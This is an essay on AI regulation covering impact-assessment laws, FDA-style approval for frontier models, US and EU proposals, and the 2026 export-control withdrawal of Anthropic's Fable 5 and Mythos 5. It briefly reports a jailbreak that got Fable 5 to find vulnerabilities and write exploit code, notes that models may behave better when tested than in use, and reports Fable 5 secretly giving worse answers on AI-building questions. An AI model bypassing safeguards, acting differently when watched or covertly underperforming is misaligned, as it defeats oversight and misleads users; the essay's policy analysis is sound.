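These duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. In October, Crenshaw asked for another twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology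 Act*, 2026). EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

No Colorado business ever had to write an assessment under the 2024 act, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "never implemented". The act therefore offers no evidence on whether assessments slow companies down. Its history does show that legislators had trouble defining the duty and eventually gave it up without much difficulty.

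California's privacy regulations still require larger businesses to write risk assessments when they use automated tools for significant decisions about people, though they have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026.

### Europe and Canada

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some users of high-risk AI to write a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they first use the system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the risks to those groups, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to a national authority but don't need its permission to proceed.

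Nobody has had to do this yet, either. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and the EU has since postponed them.

Canada has the longest experience with mandatory AI impact assessments. Its federal agencies must fill in an online questionnaire about automated systems they propose to use. The website scores the answers and assigns the system one of four impact levels, which determines the precautions the agency must take. A high score therefore brings extra duties, which an environmental impact statement does not. But the requirement applies only to government, so it offers little evidence about how private companies would react.

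### What mandates have produced so far

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to an American mandate for AI impact assessments already in force for private companies. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. An audit measures what a system does, whereas an impact assessment also involves predicting harms, but both are compulsory studies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

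That doesn't mean that over 370 employers broke the law. Many may not have used such tools. Others could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Critics complain, Ball reports, that a business can escape the law with even a cursory human review of the software's recommendations. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an outsider can't tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish.

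Advocates responded by asking other states for wider definitions, but a wider definition brings back the dentist's problem. Ball thinks nobody knows whether an employer who advertises a job on social media needs an assessment because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

The evidence from Canada is thin and not encouraging. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) looked at a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. Much of it consisted of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, with no room to elaborate. In the section on precautions, the agency had to say whether it had a documented process for unexpected harms, but not how the system's design might cause them. They conclude that the process may be mainly a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". However, they looked at only one form and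 did not investigate whether filling it in had changed anything inside the agency.

A similar problem has appeared in China, where companies must file written descriptions of their algorithms. Two scholars examined a partly public filing on the "hot search" list of the social network Weibo and thought that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the filing's contents.

A classroom study gives a little support to Selbst's hope that assessments make people think. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, put 38 university students into teams and gave each team one of three real templates, from Canada's government, a US federal council and Microsoft. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot for job interviews, and the rest assessed a general-purpose version. In a single 80-minute class, the students answered the same questions just before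 and just after working on their template.

Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and some began to worry about things nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses. But the templates influenced which concerns they named. Only five students named stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which included a question about it.

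With so few students and no comparison group, the study can only suggest that filling in a form prompts people to think about whatever it mentions. It also offers some support for Ball, since students with the general-purpose chatbot complained that parts of the templates didn't fit. One student noticed that organisations filling in the Canadian form had to say whether a procedure existed but could write their own, with no requirements for its contents.

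Citing the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, for the cost of assessments, Ball reports that the AI Act could add up to 17 percent to any corporate spending on AI. In the CEPS study, which Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the European Commission in 2021, the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems and assumes a company that does not yet do anything the law requires. If a company spends €1 million on AI and a tenth of that goes to high-risk systems, the study's figure implies at most €17,000 in extra costs, whereas Ball's description implies up to €170,000.

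The estimate is also of almost no use for judging impact assessments. It covers duties such as keeping records, managing data and arranging human oversight, and the EU added the rights assessment to the bill later. Ball points out that CEPS made its estimate before ChatGPT existed and that general-purpose models could push costs up. They may, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### Do AI assessments share NEPA's six conditions?

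AI impact assessments share only some of the six features that make NEPA slow.

AI impact assessments most clearly resemble NEPA reviews in their broad trigger. Colorado's 2024 act reached any business in the state whose software helped with important decisions in eight areas, from schooling to legal services. In one way it went further than NEPA, because a high-risk AI system would have needed a new assessment every year, while a road needs only one environmental study. New York's law has a narrow trigger, and as a result hardly anyone publishes anything under it.

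The duty to analyse was also fairly open-ended. The Colorado act gave more guidance than NEPA does, listing seven things an assessment must contain, but one of them was any "reasonably foreseeable" risk of discrimination, and a lawyer can always argue that another risk was foreseeable. However, environmental statements grew because courts kept finding gaps in them. AI assessments would more likely stay short if no court reviewed them in the same way.

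A company can't use a number to prove that its assessment is adequate. Colorado's act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, without setting a threshold. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a business that completed the assessment and met the act's other duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care. The attorney general could try to rebut that presumption, but completing the assessment still left a company in a safer legal position. NEPA offers no such presumption, and lawsuits often begin once an environmental impact statement is finished.

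Deadlines matter much less for AI impact assessments than under NEPA. A pipeline company has to wait for an agency to finish the environmental study, while an AI company writes its own assessment and can hire more people if the work is slow. Neither Colorado nor the EU makes the company wait for a regulator's reply.

The biggest difference is who can bring a challenge. Colorado left enforcement to the attorney general in its 2024 law and again in its 2026 law. Until 2030, the 2026 law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before the attorney general can act. Each legislature makes this choice for itself, and some have considered alternatives. Ball notes that a New Mexico bill would have let private parties sue.

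A state attorney general can ask a judge to order a company to end an unlawful practice, though the most important court order in Colorado so far stopped the law itself. A wind farm needs a permit that depends on its environmental study, whereas software is usually already running, so a dispute over the paperwork doesn't hold it up by default.

### Delay, cost, avoidance or empty forms

On this evidence, a law like Colorado's would be unlikely to cause the kind of delay NEPA causes. Like NEPA, Colorado's law had a broad trigger and a vague duty, but it didn't have many challengers or require a study before a permit could be issued. Companies might still choose to wait while their lawyers work out what the definitions cover.

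The total cost is unknown. It would depend on how many businesses the law covered and how often they had to redo their assessments, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone could find out.

There is better evidence for avoidance. Businesses may decide that the law doesn't apply to them, which is one likely reason for New York's missing audits. They may also avoid using AI, as Ball predicts, or stay out of the state. The law firm Taft reports in *Colorado Act Legislation* that many in the technology industry said the 2024 act would keep companies out of Colorado. Those warnings came from people who wanted the law changed, and no one can check them now.

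The failure observers have reported in existing schemes in Canada and China is empty form-filling. The reports are few, but they are consistent with the incentives, since a company has little reason to write a good assessment if no one outside the company can challenge it.

Metcalf and colleagues would fix this by having a regulator accept or reject each assessment and letting the public take the regulator to court. That would probably make the assessments more honest. It would also add the two conditions that Colorado's law lacked: many people could bring a challenge, and a court could cancel the approval that a system needed. A legislature that follows their advice should expect better assessments and longer waits, whereas Colorado's 2024 model would probably cause few delays but produce many unread forms.

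## Who could block a model if release required government approval?

Colorado's 2024 law would have let a company use the software as soon as it finished its impact assessment. If the law required approval before deployment, the company would have to wait for the government's decision, and the government could refuse.

Supporters often call this idea "an FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well the comparison holds up. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of drug regulation at the FDA. (Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, supported the paper.)

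### How approval works

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. A firm must test its product before taking some further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many laws have only one of these. Having both matters because a firm that needs permission will usually test more than it would have chosen to, and in the way the regulator prefers.

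A drug company registers a new molecule with the FDA before testing it on people. Early trials check whether the drug is toxic, and later ones check whether it helps patients. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then submits an enormous file, and the agency decides whether the drug can be sold. After approval, the FDA can still ask for more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

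A similar law for AI would probably require a review of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer, a government laboratory or a private evaluator would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. An agency would then use the results to decide whether to approve the release. Depending on the law, it could refuse because the developer had skipped a required test or because the model was too dangerous. The developer could appeal to a court, but would normally have to show that the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful.

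### Who could sue over an approval

Only one agency could refuse the licence, but because an approval is an agency action, opponents could still challenge it in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, as they do with pipeline approvals.

In 2022, doctors and medical groups who oppose abortion sued the FDA over its 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. A federal judge in Texas suspended the approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court kept the drug on sale while the case continued, and in 2024 it ruled unanimously that the plaintiffs had no standing, because the FDA's decisions had not injured them.

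People who live near a planned pipeline can usually show that it affects them. It's harder to show an injury from a chatbot that might one day help a terrorist, so an AI licence would probably attract fewer challengers than a pipeline permit. A competitor that lost sales might find it easier to get into court.

Congress could avoid most of these suits by letting developers release models unless an agency steps in. The agency would then have no approval for anyone to challenge. An outsider could still complain that it had failed to act, but in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. (That case was also about the FDA. Prisoners on death row wanted it to stop states from using certain drugs for executions.)

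A licence could even trigger review under NEPA itself, as other federal permits can. The FDA handles this by giving most drug approvals a categorical exclusion, and an AI agency would presumably do the same.

### Where frontier models differ from drugs

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after release. Researchers can combine results from thousands of patients because a drug is the same molecule in the first trial and in the pharmacy. Carpenter and Ezell point out that customers can train a model further or connect it to other software, either of which might make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide how large a change needs a new approval. A strict rule would make small updates wait, but a loose one could let a developer get approval for a less dangerous version and then alter it.

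A model can also do harm before anyone releases it. A failed drug mostly goes unused, but a thief could copy an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model elsewhere. This raises the question of whether developers should need permission even to train a dangerous model.

The biggest difference is that tests can measure a drug's risks better than an AI model's. The FDA knows where to look for most of a drug's risks. Liver damage, for example, has standard measurements, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour (a method called red teaming), but they test only the scenarios they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.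 A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

Regulators would also know much less about AI developers than about banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see hundreds or thousands of indicators for each large institution every quarter. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to finish the studies they promise. Five years after it approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

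Few companies have the money and computing power to train a frontier model, which would make AI easier to regulate. The operators of the data centres they use might also notice a training run. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with a manageable number of firms. This advantage would weaken if training became cheaper or developers moved to countries with looser rules.

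Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, mainly because the rules would be hard to enforce and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't rule out requiring approval later, and suggest that regulators could learn from lighter rules first. The FDA developed this way. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became mandatory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, however, that a severe enough first disaster may leave no chance to learn from it.

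Their point about indicators matters most for delay. Without an accepted measure of danger, an agency could keep asking for more tests, and a developer would have no way to prove it had done enough. Environmental impact statements grew longer for a similar reason, although those agencies were worried about what judges would accept.

### Would the regulator be slow?

Milton and Rose Friedman gave a well-known explanation of why regulators are slow in *Free to Choose* (1980). If an FDA official approves a drug that kills people, the victims' families will know what happened and Congress may hold hearings. If the official delays a good drug, people also die, but almost nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

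Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year, and another year of trials would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 2,000 people from 5 percent to 1 percent. The extra trials would prevent 80 deaths on average, but 1,000 people would die because the drug was delayed. An official who gets blamed only for disasters still has a reason to ask for the extra year.

Caution can be right. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data on thalidomide, and the United States avoided birth defects on the scale that the drug caused in Europe.

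In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and he attributes part of that time to regulators' pessimism about new drugs. But the FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application within about ten months of accepting it. Trials take up most of the remaining time, and companies would run some of them anyway. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's point that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. If blame makes the FDA cautious, that caution would mostly affect how much evidence it demands.

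Nuclear power gives mixed evidence on whether fear of blame for an accident makes regulators slow. The Atomic Energy Commission had a backlog in the early 1970s, but it came partly from the agency's new environmental duties, and by 1973 the average review for a construction permit took less than ten months.

Since 1975 a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has regulated safety without also having to promote the industry. Southern Company applied to it in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and got one nearly four years later, in February 2012. The long wait fits the Friedmans' argument about a regulator whose only job is safety. The comparison is loose, though, because the Vogtle licence covered operation as well as construction, the reactor design was still changing, and safety rules had grown since the Three Mile Island accident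 in 1979.

An AI regulator might face more pressure to hurry than the FDA does. The blame argument is strongest when the people who lose from a delay don't know it, but a developer waiting for approval would know exactly which product the agency was holding up and would have plenty of money to tell the public. AIDS patients put similar pressure on the FDA in the late 1980s by protesting against delays, and the agency sped up access to experimental drugs.

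### What Anthropic proposed

None of the main federal proposals from 2026 clearly requires a developer to get permission for every release. Most require testing or reports and give the government some power to step in. States have followed a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most regulatory state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

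Amodei's plan sounds the most like approval. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies the plan would regulate. He wants AI rules modelled on those of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

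Unlike airliner certification, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would not make a developer wait for independent review before each release. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it.

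An agency could act if it found any of four violations: the developer failed to complete or publish its reports, the evaluator was unqualified or too close to the company, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

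Only the last violation is about how dangerous the model is. The others are procedural, and "enough time" could lead to disputes like those NEPA plaintiffs raise over whether a study was thorough enough. But here only the agency could raise the objection. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for any penalty and giving developers a fast appeal.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its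 developer's controls.

Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. This restriction matters because the government had already used export controls over the summer to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

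This is close to the opposite of vetocracy, in which many opponents can each delay a project such as a pipeline. Here the evaluator, the department and the judge would all have to agree before anyone could stop a model. If each acted correctly on four out of five dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, they would stop only about half of those models. In practice their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because the judge would see the evaluator's evidence, but each extra step still adds a chance to miss a dangerous model.

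An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill represents the proposals in the framework, but it is narrower in some ways. The framework listed going to court as one of several options, while the bill makes it the only one. The bill also requires an imminent risk, while the framework proposed requiring a significant one. When Anthropic announced its *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, it called for blocking powers that went beyond existing proposals in Congress.

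Safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the company's business interests won out and that the bill arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics also disliked the lack of licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about such "evaluator shopping" in its framework. The company has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

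OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, interprets the plan as giving the evaluator no power to block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to comply with whatever Congress passes, which is a reason to read their proposals carefully but not to assume they are wrong about what is workable.

### What Congress is considering

The most developed bill was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 2 June. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (FPF, *Frontier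 AI Goes Federal*), which is ten times Anthropic's threshold.

Seven weeks later, the two representatives and four cosponsors introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the speed as a pleasant surprise.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop the deployment of risky models, Politico reports. It would also require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government would license private organisations to verify the work of the largest developers. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

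The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could enforce the penalties, so one developer could in theory face dozens of enforcers. But they would all be public officials, so the bill still has far fewer potential challengers than NEPA.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters reported in September. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might also be able to ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions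 in federal court.

By that account, the Senate plan and Anthropic's draft differ over who has to go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to win in court before it can block a model, so if a case takes three months, a dangerous model could stay in use that whole time. Under the Senate plan, the government could block the model first, so a safe model might be unavailable while the developer sued. Anthropic's framework mentions a compromise for emergencies, a temporary block that ends after a set time unless a court upholds it.

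The senators also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government to have a larger role in reviewing models and has released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026.

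| Proposal | Must a developer get permission before release? | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | No | An agency, possibly only through a court | Company proposal from June |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Company is rewriting part of it |
| Great American AI Act | No general requirement reported | See the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it | Discussion draft from June |
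| FRONTIER Act | No, but it must publish a report by the release date | The federal government | In House committees since 23 July |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not in the reported terms | The federal government, subject to a court challenge | Talks stalled in September |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election because the two parties had not agreed on a bill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

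### Europe's power to act after release

The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models either. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model crosses a computing threshold, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

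So a slow official in Brussels doesn't hold up a release. But if a model is dangerous, it stays in use until the official acts. A recall works reasonably well when the model runs on the developer's own servers. It is much less effective if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. For those models, a check before release may be the only one that works.

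### How a review compares with the gap between models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, then Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 after gaps of 75, 111 and 73 days, an average of about 86 days. If an agency had to approve every version, a developer releasing at that pace would need a new approval roughly every three months.

During a 30-day review, the developer can work on its next model, so it still releases a model every 86 days, but each one comes out a month late. Users can keep using the old model, so they lose a month of the new one's improvements. The loss could be small for someone writing emails and large for someone who needs a new model to find security flaws.

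With a 90-day review, the developer finishes the next model about four days before it can release the current one, so the public is always roughly one version behind. If the agency can review only one of the company's models at a time, a queue builds up and each model waits about four days longer than the one before.

Environmental reviews averaged 4.2 years in 2022, nearly 18 times as long as one of these gaps. A review of that length would have delayed Opus 4 until August 2029. Nobody has proposed anything like that for AI, but NEPA's drafters had a 90-day review in mind.

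## What happened when Washington restricted releases without a licensing law?

In June 2026 no US law required a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, but the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. These events are a rough test of an idea behind many complaints about NEPA, that companies face fewer obstacles when the government follows less formal procedure.

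### A voluntary programme

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations, to secure their own software. The Trump administration then spent weeks arguing over how strict its response should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model, but Trump chose not to sign it, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

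Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

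That promise covered only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserved every power departments already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Officials had until 1 August to set up the voluntary programme, so it did not exist yet when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

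At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

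Export controls normally require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that these letters don't need those departments' approval and that this one had no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

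The legal basis was shaky. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is a stretch to call use of Fable 5 a release of the technology, because users see the model's answers but never its weights or code. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign national.

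On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that NEPA plaintiffs rely on, so a challenger has fewer arguments.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic provide it to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

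Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the concessions the company made. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and a weaker model answers those. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. SpaceX made a comparable bargain over the environmental review of its Texas launch site.

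Before Anthropic's dispute was over, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and offered a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned for 26 June. But it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the public and from people defending against cyberattacks. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

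| Model | Restriction began | How it ended | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Approved organisations could have it from 26 June; controls ended on 30 June | 14 days for approved organisations, longer for others |
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Public access returned on 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Government had cleared a broad launch by 8 July | About 12 days |

### The unpublished framework

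The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and did not publish it. The hacking test and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself is not. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" doesn't mean officials will broadcast them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

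Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August. According to their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national security risk", but it does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

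A developer could therefore end up having to satisfy many officials, as the Port of Oakland did. Before GPT-5.6 came out, Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. But the president can overrule all these officials, while nobody had that power over the officials the port had to satisfy.

The framework also limits employees' access to a model under review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a 30-day review could delay a developer's research as well as its sales, because its researchers couldn't use the new model to help build the next one.

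The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it doesn't cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, as Nolan points out. American developers of open models aren't sure that being left out helps them, since customers might prefer a closed model that the government has looked at. In a September letter, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen it (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

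### Licensing without requirements

When Trump signed the executive order, Ball called it a licensing system in disguise. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that events had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get approval. Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, joined OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had its own model held back, so he has an interest in the outcome of this argument.

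The signals before 12 June support his complaint. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thought OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised the company for releasing it widely. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic reports that it worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A company could reasonably conclude from this that it was free to launch.

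In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball argues that procedure would have helped by protecting companies from the impulses of politicians. He uses the example of the FDA, which can reject a drug only for reasons that Congress has written into law. It has to tell the company in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal, first inside the agency and then in court. Ball doesn't want to copy the FDA, though, and would prefer to have private bodies check models under public supervision.

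Before the shutdown, users had discovered that Anthropic was secretly making Fable 5 give worse answers to some questions about building AI models. Ball thinks politicians are well suited to judge that, because it is a question of fairness that requires no laboratory work. But he considers the danger of a particular jailbreak a technical question. The officials who decided it had little time or technical background, and they already disliked the company.

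Ball also blames Anthropic, which he thinks was naive to release the model without explicit approval while it was fighting with the administration. One of his readers replied that it was hard to see what the company should have done differently, because it had already briefed the government and no safeguard available today stops every jailbreak. The reader also doubted that approval would have protected Anthropic once someone found a partial jailbreak.

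*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that the directive was worse than licensing. It opposes licensing too, and had warned against it when the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett proposed an FDA for AI. It compares the directive to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without explaining why. The essay predicts that companies will slow down their releases because they can't tell when the government might step in.

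Nineteen days is a short delay by the standards of FDA drug approval, but a company can plan around a slow process if it knows the steps, and not around a letter that arrives on a Friday evening. Secret rules also leave more room for abuse than an FDA-style process would. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported this happening, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

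### The case for acting quickly

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Another official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

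There is a good argument for a power like this. Anthropic can restore Fable 5 after a shutdown, but nobody can undo the theft of a government's secrets. If a jailbreak really did give every user Mythos-level hacking abilities, a month of notice and comment would give attackers a month to use them. Some secrecy also makes sense, because an official who describes a jailbreak in public teaches people how to use it.

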